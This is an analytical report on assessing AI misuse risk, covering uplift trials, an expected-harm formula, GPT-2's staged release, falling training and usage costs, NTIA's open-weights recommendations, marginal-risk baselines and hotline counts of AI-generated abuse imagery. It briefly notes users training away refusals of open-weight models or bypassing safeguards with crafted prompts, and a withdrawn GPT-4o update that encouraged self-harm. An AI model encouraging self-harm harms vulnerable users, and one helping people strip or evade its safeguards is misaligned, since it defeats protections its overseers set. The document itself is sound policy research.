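# Assessing the misuse risk of widely accessible AI capabilities and of frontier AI research

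## Dual-use risk, and why cost and novelty matter

A technology is dual-use when people can use it for both beneficial and harmful ends. Export officials and biologists used the term long before it was applied to artificial intelligence (AI). A model that drafts business letters can also draft fraudulent ones, and a model that finds flaws in software can help intruders as well as maintainers. Because nearly every general-purpose capability is dual-use, the label is little help in assessing risk. Companies, governments and scientific journals have to judge how much harm would follow if a particular group of people got hold of a particular capability or result, and how much of that harm anyone could prevent by withholding it.

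The judgement depends heavily on how many people already have the capability. A new capability usually exists only in frontier models, the most capable general AI models at a given date. Only a few organisations have the money and staff to build these models, and they decide who may use them. Some years later, or sometimes only months later, anyone who can rent a computer for an afternoon may have roughly the same capability. While few organisations have it, one company's decision can matter enormously, but there is hardly any experience of misuse to inform that decision. Nobody can take the capability back once it has spread, although by then there may be plenty of evidence about misuse.

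### Threat models, baselines and uplift

To judge misuse risk, an assessor needs a threat model, a stated account of who would cause harm, with what resources and by what steps. "Criminals might use it" is too vague to test, but testers can recruit people who resemble a lone graduate with a few thousand dollars and six months, and watch how far they get. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, argues that developers routinely leave such assumptions implicit, and proposes describing every potential attacker by six attributes: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organisational capacity, infrastructure, money and time. Without explicit descriptions of this kind, two companies can both report a low risk while having quite different attackers in mind.

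The baseline is what the same person could do without the model or result under assessment. Uplift is the measured improvement in people's performance with an AI system, compared with a control group without it. In an uplift trial, researchers randomly split similar people into two groups, give one group the system, set everyone the same task and compare the results. If 30 of 100 people finish the task with the system and 20 of 100 finish without it, the uplift is 10 percentage points.

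The uplift a trial measures depends heavily on what the control group may use. If the group has only a search engine, the trial measures what the model adds to searching. If it also has last year's models, the uplift will probably be smaller. Zhang notes that such comparisons need a shared baseline and that assessors often struggle to establish one. This is partly because the baseline changes whenever somebody publishes another capable model.

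A developer's control over a model after release depends on who holds its weights (also called parameters), the numbers that the model learns in training and that determine its output. A closed model stays on its developer's servers. Users send it text and get text back, and the developer can log requests, refuse some of them and block users. Anyone can download, run and modify the weights of an open-weight model.

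The US telecommunications agency NTIA describes three consequences of publishing weights. Users can customise the model beyond what its developer intended, including by training away its refusals, and this takes far less skill and computing power than building a model from scratch. The developer cannot recall the weights, since copies keep circulating after the download page has gone. Users can also run the model on their own machines, where the developer cannot see what they do. Users bypass the safeguards of closed models too, for instance with cleverly worded prompts, but the developer of a closed model has some chance of noticing.

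### An expression for expected harm

A simple product keeps these considerations apart:

**expected harm = number of capable people × chance that one of them attempts harm × chance that an attempt succeeds × damage per success**

or, in letters, H = N × a × s × D.

As a hypothetical example, suppose 500 people at a few companies can use a capability, one in 10,000 of them would try to do harm with it in a given year, half of all attempts succeed, and each success does $1 million of damage. Expected harm is then 500 × 0.0001 × 0.5 × $1 million, or $25,000 a year. If five million people have the capability and nothing else changes, expected harm rises to $250 million a year. If defenders also learn to stop nine in ten of the attempts that would have succeeded, it falls to $25 million, which is still a thousand times the original figure even though each attempt is only a tenth as likely to succeed.

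Spread raises N by definition, and falling cost is one of the main causes of spread. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes two effects of better chips and algorithms. The access effect is that a given level of performance takes less money to reach, so more people can reach it. The performance effect is that a given budget buys a better model. The largest spenders therefore keep reaching new capabilities first, including dangerous ones. This means that new kinds of damage, and perhaps the largest values of D, tend to appear while N is still small.

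The chance of an attempt, a, is harder to estimate. It probably rises as a capability spreads, because staff at a large company are bound by contracts and have their access logged, while the general public includes professional thieves, and someone running downloaded weights at home leaves fewer traces. But the early holders of a hacking tool may include governments that intend to use it, so a can be high even when N is small.

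An attack's chance of success can rise as attackers learn from one another and better tools make up for skills they lack, or fall as defenders learn. Pilz and colleagues suggest that companies with the strongest models could use them to find software flaws before people with weaker models exploit them, which would make the time between a capability's first appearance and its spread very valuable. They do not expect this to work in every field, and warn that in biotechnology attackers may keep a large advantage even against defenders with better models.

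The expression multiplies averages, which is valid only if the terms vary independently across people. If the people most inclined to do harm are also the least able, the product overstates the danger. On the other hand, a single well-funded group that is both willing and able can contribute more risk than a million idle users, even if the average describes those users accurately. The usual remedy is to calculate the product separately for each kind of attacker in the threat model and add the results. Even then, nobody has good estimates of a or D for rare catastrophes, so in those cases the expression is more useful for identifying which term a decision would change than for producing a number.

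A decision about release depends on the change in H. If five million people are already capable and the expected harm is $250 million, a further release that makes another 100,000 people capable adds $5 million, or 2%. This addition is the marginal risk of the release, and it can be small because the total is already large.

### Bird flu and dual-use research of concern

Biologists had to decide what to do about a dangerous research result well before AI developers did. In 2011, Ron Fouchier's group at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam submitted a paper on H5N1 bird flu to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's group at the University of Wisconsin–Madison submitted one to *Nature*. Both groups had produced viruses that passed through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers commonly use as stand-ins for people. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people with confirmed infections but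 did not spread readily from person to person, so the result was alarming. It was also arguably useful, because health officials could learn from it what to look for in wild viruses.

In December 2011 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel that advises the US government, recommended that the journals publish the conclusions without the methods and details that would let others repeat the work. Scientists and health officials with a legitimate need could still have received the full version. AI developers now call this approach managed access, which means giving a model, dataset or method only to vetted people, often in tiers. The scheme would have been hard to run because somebody had to decide who qualified, across many countries with different export and disclosure laws, and no institution existed to do this.

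Flu researchers paused the experiments in January 2012, initially for 60 days, but the pause lasted about a year. A World Health Organization meeting that February favoured full publication after a delay. In March the advisory board reviewed revised manuscripts and changed its position, unanimously on Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 on Fouchier's. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June, both with the methods included.

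The system of review lasted. Also in March 2012, the US government told its agencies to screen the life-science projects they ran or funded for "dual-use research of concern", roughly, research whose results someone could directly misapply to cause serious and widespread harm. The policy covered 15 agents and toxins and seven kinds of experiment, and a further policy in 2014 gave duties to universities and other institutions. Screening was meant to happen before and during the work, when a funder can still change the design. By the time a finished manuscript reaches a journal, the authors, their colleagues and the reviewers have all read the methods.

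### GPT-2, withheld and copied

OpenAI cited the debates in biotechnology and cybersecurity when it announced GPT-2 in February 2019. GPT-2 was a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, trained to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages, and it wrote passages that could pass for human work. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) listed possible misuses: misleading news articles, online impersonation, and the automated production of abusive or fake social media posts, spam and phishing messages. OpenAI released only a version about 8% of the size and withheld the full model's weights, the dataset and the training code.

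OpenAI called the decision an experiment, said it was not sure the decision was right, and acknowledged that some researchers could reproduce the model and publish it themselves. It hoped to hold N down for a while, so that fewer organisations would have such a model at first and everyone else would have more time to discuss the consequences.

In May 2019 OpenAI called the approach staged release, meaning that it would publish a family of models gradually, from small to large, so that people could study each one before the next came out. It released a model of 345 million parameters and shared the larger ones with selected partners. Its reasons for doing so correspond fairly closely to the expression. It considered how easily various users could generate coherent text with each size, how soon others would replicate the models, any evidence of use in the wild, and demand for beneficial uses.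 It judged that many actors could already train a model as good as the 345-million one.

By August, when OpenAI released the 774-million-parameter model, it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Its partners at Cornell University had found that 72% of readers in one group judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real articles from *The New York Times*. However, a person had first picked some of the better GPT-2 samples, as a real propagandist would.

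The full model followed in November 2019. OpenAI reported that readers gave its text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the 774-million model, and said this small increase made it more inclined to release the full model. But the size of the increase depends on the baseline. The medium-sized model from May had scored 6.07, so the score rose by 0.84 over the last two releases, compared with 0.19 for the last one alone. Other partners had shown that extremists could train GPT-2 to write propaganda for four different ideologies. OpenAI's own detector caught about 95% of the full model's output, which OpenAI considered too low to rely on alone. The company had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far", but conceded that it could not know of every threat and that motivated people could build such models without its help.

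Two master's students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, had done that in August with no previous experience in language modelling. In *OpenGPT-2*, they and their colleagues put the cost of training the full-size model at about $50,000 of cloud computing, which Google supplied. They adapted the code of Grover, a similar model. Because OpenAI had not released its dataset, they built their own version from pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. Their model scored close to the original on most tests of next-word prediction. They published the weights, arguing that many others could replicate GPT-2 and that models like it were the best available tools for detecting the text such models generate.

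Opinions on staged release divided along these lines. Cohen said in MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) that withholding the model slowed research on countermeasures more than it slowed replication. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, thought staged release was of little use for work so easy to replicate but might set a precedent. Peter Eckersley of the Partnership on AI, an industry and civil-society body to which OpenAI belonged, called it "a useful experiment".

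The underlying disagreement was about whether publication helps attackers or defenders more. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, argue that the answer depends on factors such as whether an adequate defence is possible and whether people outside the scientific community would discover the knowledge anyway. They also think AI researchers had borrowed too much from computer security, where disclosing a flaw often favours defenders. A software company can patch a flaw once it learns of it, but there is no obvious way to stop readers from finding a fake news story convincing.

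On the independent-discovery half of that test, the evidence was clearly against withholding GPT-2. There is less evidence about harm. OpenAI found little misuse while it restricted the full model, which is equally consistent with the restriction having worked and with there having been little misuse to prevent. Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director at the time, looked back on the decision in a 2024 essay quoted by the software developer Simon Willison (2024). He compared forecasting AI risks to trading in financial markets, where someone can be right about what will happen and still be unlikely to get the timing right.

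### What a GPT-2 costs to train

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, has repeatedly tested how cheaply he can train a GPT-2 model. He estimates that training the original took 168 hours on 32 of Google's TPU v3 chips and cost about $43,000, at $8 per chip-hour (Willison, 2026). In 2024 he reproduced the full model in 24 hours for $672 (Tom's Hardware, *Former Tesla AI Director reproduces GPT-2 in 24 hours for only $672*). His later project nanochat slightly outperformed GPT-2 after 12 hours of training (Willison, 2025), and by January 2026 it needed only about three hours.

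| Date | Training run | Machine time | Price per hour | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | OpenAI's original GPT-2 | 168 hours on 32 TPU v3 chips | $256 | about $43,000 |
| August 2019 | Gokaslan and Cohen's replication | not given | not given | about $50,000 |
| 2024 | Karpathy's reproduction | 24 hours on 8 Nvidia H100 chips | $28 | $672 |
| October 2025 | Karpathy's nanochat | 12 hours on 8 H100 chips | about $24 | about $290 |
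| January 2026 | Karpathy's nanochat, improved | 3.04 hours on 8 H100 chips | about $24 | about $73 |

The $20 figure that also circulates is for the smallest GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, which Karpathy trained in 90 minutes in May 2024 (Willison, 2024). The totals in the table cover a single successful training run at rental rates and exclude salaries and failed attempts. The 2026 run produced a model that beat GPT-2's score on a combined measure of 22 tests, but it was not an exact copy of GPT-2.

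The cost fell from $43,000 to $73 in seven years, a factor of nearly 600, or about 2.5 per year. The hourly price of the machines fell by a factor of about 11, and the hours needed fell by a factor of about 55. The drop in hours reflects better hardware as well as better software, since an H100 does far more computation in an hour than the older chips. But the 2024 and 2026 runs used the same kind of machine, and the hours still fell from 24 to 3, so better code, methods and data must account for most of that eightfold drop.

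The research nonprofit METR (2026) examined a contest to train the smallest GPT-2 model to a fixed standard as fast as possible. Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 contributors set 77 successive records, each with a new version of the training code, and cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes. METR cautions that training such a small model probably looks very different from training one with a hundred billion parameters or more.

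Pilz and colleagues describe the general mechanism in two steps. Hardware determines how many computing operations a given investment buys, and algorithms determine how much performance those operations produce. If i is the investment, f_h the hardware conversion and f_a the algorithmic one, performance is p = f_a(f_h(i)), and both functions improve over time. Pilz and colleagues cite a doubling in operations per dollar about every two years for chips, and a halving of the computing needed every nine months for image-recognition algorithms. Together, these rates make a given result about 3.6 times cheaper each year. That agrees well with their example of an image classifier that cost over $1,000 to train in 2017 and $5 in 2021, and it is somewhat faster than the long-run rate for GPT-2.

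Falling prices don't explain the first replication of GPT-2, since Gokaslan and Cohen's run cost slightly more than Karpathy's estimate for the original. In those six months, knowledge had spread through OpenAI's paper, Grover's reusable code and the demonstration that such a model could be built. Novelty had been a bigger barrier to copying GPT-2 than cost, but it lasted only months, while the price took years to fall to what a hobbyist could afford. An assessor who asked only who could afford $43,000 would have missed the two students, because Google provided their computing. By the time anyone could train a GPT-2 for $73, doing so added almost no risk, because much stronger models were free to download.

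### The price of using a model

Most people who misuse a model will pay for access or download an existing one rather than train their own, so the cost that matters for them is that of running a model. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), from the research group Epoch AI, reports that the lowest price of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill fell by about 47% a quarter, or about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, it cost about 30 cents a question to score 75% on a multiple-choice test of PhD-level physics, chemistry and biology. Under 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents.

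The rate at which prices fall varies by subject, from 7–10 times a year on game puzzles to 16–19 times on mathematics. *The Price of Progress* (2025), an MIT study that used a different method, put the fall at roughly 5 to 10 times a year. For misuse, the most important detail in Epoch AI's figures may be that the decline slows with age. When a level of performance is new, its price falls at a pace equivalent to 75 times a year, but two years later the pace is 4.7 times a year. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can charge a premium only until competitors catch up. If so, high prices limit access to a new capability only briefly.

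Lower prices can raise the chance of success as well as the number of users. At the old price, $100 paid for about 330 of those science questions. At the new price, it pays for 250,000. Suppose an automated task works once in a thousand independent tries. The chance of at least one success is about 28% with 330 tries and almost certain with 250,000. This helps an attacker mainly where failures have no serious consequences and successes are easy to recognise, as when scanning software for flaws. It helps much less when each attempt takes weeks in a laboratory.

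Roodman and Bye caution that benchmarks are an imperfect proxy for real costs and that their numbers are not exact. In the comments on the article, one reader pointed out that investors are covering AI companies' losses, so part of the fall in prices is subsidy. This hardly affects misuse risk, because attackers pay the subsidised price too. Another reader observed that answering a test question is much cheaper than finishing open-ended work, which involves retries and checks. This objection matters more for misuse, because most serious harm takes many steps, and the cost of completing all of them may be falling much more slowly than by a factor of 13 a year.

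A closed model that costs a fraction of a cent per question reaches far more people than one that costs 30 cents, but its developer can still monitor for abuse and close accounts. Developers lose this control over a capability when someone publishes the weights of a similarly capable model. Epoch AI found in 2025 that the best open models able to run on a consumer graphics card trailed the frontier by a year or less.

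## The 2024 US report on open weights and the idea of marginal risk

By early 2024 anyone could download fairly capable language models, and researchers and officials disagreed about whether governments should let this continue. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI had told the Department of Commerce to report on the question, and NTIA, the agency given the job, invited public comments in February 2024. That same month, *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) argued that most existing research could not settle the question, because it showed that open-weight models could help with harmful tasks but rarely showed that they helped more than the tools people already had.

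The paper's 25 authors came mostly from universities and civil-society groups, though a few worked for organisations that publish or host open models, such as Meta and Hugging Face. They measured marginal risk against closed models and older technology such as web search. Some readers took "marginal" to mean "small", and the authors explained in a reply to one of them on AI Snake Oil that marginal risk meant risk compared with the alternatives and could be high or low.

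### Six steps for assessing a misuse

Kapoor and colleagues adapted their method from threat modelling in computer security. One of their two worked examples is automated vulnerability detection, in which software searches other software for flaws an attacker could exploit.

The assessor first identifies the threat by writing a threat model. Here the attackers range from lone hackers to states. The assessor then describes the risk that exists without open-weight models. This risk was already considerable, because an attacker needs only one working flaw while a defender has to deal with all of them, and attackers had used automated tools to search for flaws for years. The third step is to describe the existing defences. Companies layer their security so that one flaw does not expose everything, run the same search tools on their own code, and pay outsiders who report flaws.

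The assessor looks for evidence of marginal risk only at the fourth step. Kapoor and colleagues knew of no case in which a malicious user had automated the search with an open model. They also gave the same code, which contained a recently disclosed flaw, to ChatGPT, a closed system, and Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta. Both found the flaw. OpenAI could in principle have seen the request to ChatGPT, but a request like this looks much the same whether it comes from a maintainer or an intruder. Being able to monitor a closed model may therefore be only a small advantage against this kind of misuse.

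The fifth step is to assess how easily defenders could respond to any new risk, including by using the models themselves. For example, researchers had already used language models to extend the coverage of a popular flaw-finding tool. The final step is to state the uncertainties and assumptions. In this case, they were that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and invest in using them, and that the balance between attack and defence would not change dramatically as models improved.

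Kapoor and colleagues concluded that the marginal risk from the models of early 2024 was low. That conclusion depends on the assumptions listed in the sixth step, so if one of them fails, somebody has to do the assessment again.

The same six steps led to the opposite conclusion for sexual images of real people made without their consent. People had long made such images with Photoshop, but open image models let non-experts make them on a laptop, and there were already victims. Kapoor and colleagues found considerable marginal risk and few plausible defences.

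They then scored seven earlier studies, each on a different kind of misuse, by whether they covered each step. Nearly all of the studies identified the threat clearly, but the four on phishing, malware, disinformation and biological weapons offered no evidence of marginal risk. The studies of voice-cloning scams and non-consensual images offered some. Only the study of computer-generated child sexual abuse material covered all six steps.

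The gaps were often in the parts of an attack that have little to do with AI. The disinformation study showed that language models make propaganda cheaper to write, but a propagandist also has to run convincing accounts and avoid moderators, which probably costs more than the writing. The phishing study did not examine whether the fake emails would get past the filters in email services and operating systems. The biological study did not compare its results with what a person could learn from the internet, or mention controls on buying the raw materials.

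This does not show that the risks were low. Kapoor and colleagues say that a study can be incomplete without being flawed, but that an incomplete study is not enough on its own to demonstrate added risk. They also chose the seven studies themselves, and did not require that a study had set out to compare open models with anything. I think the scores describe the research of the time fairly well but provide very little evidence about how large the risks were.

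Those who proposed the method also acknowledge its limits. It offers no way to weigh the benefits of a release against the added risk, it covers only kinds of harm that someone has already thought of, and it cannot make developers and online platforms cooperate when a defence needs both.

### What NTIA recommended

NTIA received 332 comments, and most of those that discussed the method favoured an analysis of marginal risk. NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, published in July 2024, sets three conditions for calling a risk marginal. The risk must be greater when a model's weights are widely available than when they are not. It must be greater than the risk from other technologies, such as search engines, and from AI models too small for the report to cover. And it must come from future releases, in addition to the risk from models whose weights are already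 public.

The third condition exists because restrictions work best on models that have not yet been published. NTIA also warned against distributing an unsafe open model just because equally unsafe systems already exist.

The executive order had limited the report to models with at least tens of billions of parameters. This left out most of the image generators used to make the sexual imagery for which Kapoor and colleagues had found the clearest marginal risk. Size was also becoming a poor guide to ability. Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 outperformed the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 on several tests.

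NTIA considered three policies. The first was to restrict the publication of weights, for instance through bans, export controls or compulsory staged release. This might keep some dangerous tools from criminals and rival states, but it would also hamper safety research, and would achieve little if developers abroad kept publishing. The second was to accept openness or promote it with subsidies and procurement rules, which would burden developers least but leave the government poorly placed to notice new dangers. NTIA chose the third, which was to monitor the models and build up the ability to respond. It found too little evidence either to justify restrictions at the time or to rule them out for the future. It also admitted that the government could not yet monitor and respond to many of the risks.

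Monitoring may produce the evidence that would justify withholding a model only after its release, because researchers mostly study models that are already public. NTIA's answer was to collect leading indicators, measurements that help predict what open-weight models will be able to do later. The most obvious one is what today's closed models can do. Another is the diffusion lag, the time between a capability appearing in a closed frontier model and appearing in an open-weight one, which NTIA called the "policymaking runway".

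If testers find a dangerous ability in a closed model in January and open models lag nine months behind, officials have until about October to confirm the finding, choose a response and put it into effect. If the lag is three months, they would need to prepare the response beforehand. NTIA's *Risks and Benefits of Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, a chapter of the report, contains estimates of the lag ranging from about six months to a year and a half. Several commenters, including Meta, doubted that anyone could give a general figure. Later measurements of the lag are more systematic than these estimates.

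NTIA wanted the government to keep a portfolio of risks, each with its own indicators, thresholds and possible responses. The report's appendix gives the example of AI helping people make a weapon. Officials would track how much training a person using the model still needs and how easily that person can buy the materials. They could respond by restricting models or materials, or by controlling how customers retrain closed models on sensitive data.

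| Where the materials are available | Average person | Bachelor's degree or hobbyist | Master's degree | Doctorate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local shop or internet | any of the three | any of the three | any of the three | restrict materials or control retraining |
| Specialist supplier, no legal restrictions | any of the three | any of the three | restrict models or materials | restrict materials |
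| Specialist supplier, light regulation | any of the three | any of the three | restrict models or materials | no action |
| Specialist supplier, heavy regulation | restrict models | restrict models | no action | no action |

NTIA offered the grid as an illustration and did not propose these particular thresholds. But the grid's columns are fixed levels of ability, which fits poorly with the third condition for marginal risk. Suppose hobbyists can already make the weapon with a published model, and a developer is about to publish an equally helpful one. The new model adds no marginal risk under the third condition, but the situation still warrants action under the grid. Both conclusions can be right, because withholding the new model would achieve little, while restricting the materials would hinder users of either model.

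### The moving baseline

If each new model is compared with the models already available, the baseline rises with every release. Suppose one kind of misuse causes $100 million of expected harm a year in 2023, and a regulator allows any release that raises the current total by no more than 5%. Developers then publish 20 models, each raising it by exactly 5%.

| Releases so far | Expected harm per year | Added by the latest release | Increase since 2023 |
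|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $105.0 million | $5.0 million | 5% |
| 5 | $127.6 million | $6.1 million | 28% |
| 10 | $162.9 million | $7.8 million | 63% |
| 20 | $265.3 million | $12.6 million | 165% |

In this example, expected harm rises to more than two and a half times its original level, even though every release passes and every developer reports its marginal risk accurately. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls it a "slippery slope" to make open releases depend on comparisons with the previous open release. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), which the UK government coordinated with contributors from 30 countries, warns that many small marginal risks can add up to an unacceptable one.

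The problem is worse when developers consider what their rivals are about to do. If two companies have equally dangerous models and each expects the other to publish, each can argue that its own release will add no risk. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) describes how companies could behave recklessly in this way partly because they expect their competitors to be reckless.

Several companies have written a version of this reasoning into their policies. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) examined the safety frameworks that 13 organisations had published by October 2025 and found that at least six referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors' models. OpenAI's framework, for example, allowed it to reduce its safeguards if another developer released a highly capable model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would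 first have to judge that the reduction did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to announce any reduction and to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

Williams and colleagues accept that the argument is intuitively reasonable, since costly safeguards on one model may do little good if an equally capable model lacks them. But they doubt that a company can tell when this is so. It would have to know how capable a rival's model is and how well its safeguards work, and companies struggle to establish either even for their own models. Total risk can also rise when the two models are equivalent, because some harms grow with the number of users and people can combine two models with different strengths to do things neither could do alone.

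A post on the forum LessWrong, *Marginal risk is BS*, also makes a moral objection. It argues that "everyone else is doing it" is sometimes an acceptable excuse, but probably not for endangering everyone's lives, and that making this reasoning the norm discourages developers from agreeing to hold back together.

Still, comparing a model with existing ones is the right way to work out what a single decision will change. It can't show whether the total risk is acceptable, because it doesn't measure the total.

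### Caps, fixed dates and repeated assessment

One reply is to set an absolute limit. The *International AI Safety Report* recommends that companies or regulators first establish a stable level of tolerable risk and judge marginal risks against it. In the example above, a cap of $150 million a year would block the ninth release, which would take the total to $155.1 million. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* more modestly recommends that assessors state increases in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from sharks. That makes different risks easier to compare, but harm could still accumulate. If every release could add up to $5 million, 20 releases could double the original harm.

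The main difficulty with a cap is estimating the total. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) attempts this for cyberattacks by translating companies' existing capability thresholds into additional expected harm per year under different release conditions. Its inputs are the authors' illustrative estimates, which they would like to replace with expert judgements, incident records and test results. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), the limits on acceptable risk in frontier AI are currently most often capability thresholds, used as a proxy for risk.

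Another reply is to keep the baseline at a fixed date. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* contrasts a "pre-AI" baseline, such as the technology of 2023, with a "post-AI" baseline that includes the most dangerous models already available. In the example, a limit of 25% above the 2023 level would stop the fifth release. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) uses a pre-AI baseline. It first estimates how each step of an attack would go without language models, using historical frequencies, case studies and expert review, and then estimates what the models add.

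A fixed baseline is easier to apply than a cap, because an assessor needs to measure only a difference. But it becomes more artificial every year, as people who work as they did in 2023 become harder to find. A large difference from 2023 also does not show that withholding one more model would help. Reporting both comparisons would avoid much of the confusion. For the tenth release in the example, a developer would report an increase of 5% over existing models and 63% since 2023, so readers could see both the release's effect and the total change. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* notes that developers were still using inconsistent baselines in 2026.

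The remaining reply is to keep assessing models after release, as NTIA proposed. This can reveal that an assumption has failed, or that defences have improved enough to make a limit unnecessarily strict. It is much less useful for correcting a mistake when the weights are open. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that OpenAI was able to withdraw an update to its closed model GPT-4o in April 2025 after outside testers found that it encouraged self-harm. OpenAI cannot do the same with its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month. For open-weight models, assessment after release mainly helps with the decision about the next release.

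### What became of the recommendations

The US government followed NTIA's advice not to restrict open weights, at least through the following year. President Trump rescinded the executive order behind the report in January 2025. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) found that in July 2025 the US had no enforceable rules specifically for open-weight models, and that White House support for American leadership in publishing them was growing. It is much less clear whether any agency built the portfolio of indicators, thresholds and prepared responses that was supposed to accompany that decision not to restrict. Research groups outside government, such as Epoch AI, have measured the diffusion lag.

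Özcan and colleagues proposed tiers of release in which developers could release models more openly if they demonstrated safety. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a more detailed scheme from China, ties the depth of testing to how close a model is to the most capable closed models. Tse, Galeev and colleagues work at Concordia AI, a social enterprise concerned with AI safety, and Z.AI, which develops the open-weight GLM models and so has a commercial interest in the rules.

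Under their scheme, an open-weight model that exceeds the best closed models would get the most intensive testing before release, an outside audit and continuous monitoring afterwards. A model on par with the best closed models would go through standardised tests, and one well below them would need only simplified tests and self-governance by the industry. Developers would repeat the relevant tests whenever they materially changed the training data, the training methods, the model's tools or how the model is released.

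The test results then help place a model in one of three zones. Developers may publish the weights of a green-zone model in full, but should restrict or stage the release of a yellow-zone model and suspend the release of a red-zone model. Tse and colleagues want testers to judge a model by what a well-resourced attacker could get out of it through further training. They set a lower threshold for danger than for a closed model, because a closed model's developer can still intervene. They also consider how well society can absorb the harm. There is no formula for combining these considerations, so two careful assessors could place the same model in different zones.

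Z.AI's own GLM-5.3 is their example of a staged release. Vetted security partners first tested the model in controlled settings. Z.AI then widened access through its servers, and it published the weights only after completing the safety evaluations.

Tse and colleagues recognise that small increases in risk can compound across releases, and ask developers to review the release threshold periodically. But a model's distance from the frontier also changes as the frontier advances. An open model that matches the closed frontier of a year earlier may count as well below today's, and so qualify for simplified tests, even if it has abilities that led a developer to restrict the earlier closed model. The red zone should still catch such a model, provided that the simplified tests are good enough to detect the dangerous ability. NTIA's leading indicators suggest a safer rule, which is to give a new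 open model the full set of tests if it matches a closed model in which testers found a dangerous ability, however far the frontier has moved since.

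## Image generators and sexual abuse imagery: assessment by counting harm

Kapoor and colleagues found that the marginal risk from open models was clearest for sexual imagery, and the harm is now common enough to count. An uplift trial would add little, since offenders already use image generators and victims already report the results. Assessors instead use reports to hotlines, counts of confirmed images, surveys of young people, and audits of apps and platforms. These methods estimate the number of successful misuses, N × a × s in the expression for expected harm, but not each term separately. They provide less information about D, the damage that each image does.

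### What the hotlines count

The best-known figures come from the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a UK organisation that assesses suspected child sexual abuse imagery from around the world and works to have it removed. Its analysts find the imagery through public reports and their own searches. The main count includes AI-generated images that meet the legal definition of abuse material and are realistic enough to pass for photographs. Analysts record cartoons and other unrealistic images separately, and found only 81 of these that were AI-generated in 2025.

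The IWF announced that analysts confirmed 6,310 AI-generated still images in the first half of 2026, more than in the whole of 2025. *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) compares this with a 2025 total of 4,512, but the IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* gives 4,586, which would make the increase 38%.

For the longer series, IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* gives a combined total of 15,036 images and videos for 2024 and 2025, so the number of still images for 2024 has to be calculated by subtraction.

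| Period | AI-generated still images | AI-generated videos |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | about 7,000 | 13 |
| 2025 | 4,586 | 3,443 |
| January to June 2026 | 6,310 | not given |

Still images fell by about a third in 2025, so part of the rise in 2026 is a recovery, although at the same pace the full-year total would reach about 12,600. Videos rose from 13 in 2024 to 3,443 in 2025, so a count of stills alone would have wrongly suggested that the problem shrank that year. The IWF's analysts believe that offenders may have moved from stills to video as open video models became available, but the IWF does not record this. Analysts put 65% of the AI-generated videos from those two years in the most severe legal category.

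The totals also depend on where analysts look and what the public sends them. If a hotline finds 1% of 500,000 images in one year and 2% of 400,000 in the next, its count rises from 5,000 to 8,000 even though the true number falls by a fifth. The IWF's 8,029 images and videos from 2025 came from only 491 reports, so a few large collections could change the total considerably. The totals also don't measure the number of victims, because offenders sometimes make large sets of images of the same child.

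Better generators may also lower the count by making AI images harder to recognise. Analysts used to identify many of them by their polished look, but in 2025 they also saw grainy, badly lit ones that resembled ordinary photographs. Stills identified as AI-generated made up 1% of the 449,298 abuse images that the IWF recorded that year. If even one in a hundred of the rest were generated images that analysts had mistaken for photographs, the true AI figure would be almost twice as high.

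Report Remove, which the IWF runs with the helpline Childline, comes closer to counting victims because children use it to report sexual images of themselves. In the first six months of 2026 it received 420 reports of images that the child believed were faked, compared with 397 in all of 2025, according to ESCB's *Hundreds of British under 18s reporting nude or sexual imagery of themselves*. By the end of June, analysts had confirmed abuse material in 268 reports involving suspected fakes. CADE Project's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* notes that the figures include ordinary image editing as well as AI. The figures also leave out children who don't know that an image exists or who tell nobody, and they can rise simply because more children hear of the service.

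Surveys reach some of the people who never contact a hotline. The US child-safety nonprofit Thorn surveyed 1,200 Americans aged 13 to 20 for *Deepfake Nudes & Young People* (2025), and about 1 in 17 said someone had made a fake nude of them. The same rate among the UK's roughly four million 13- to 17-year-olds would mean more than 200,000 victims. The survey covered a different country and a longer period, and respondents may have misremembered or misunderstood the question, but these factors probably can't explain the whole gap between 200,000 and 420.

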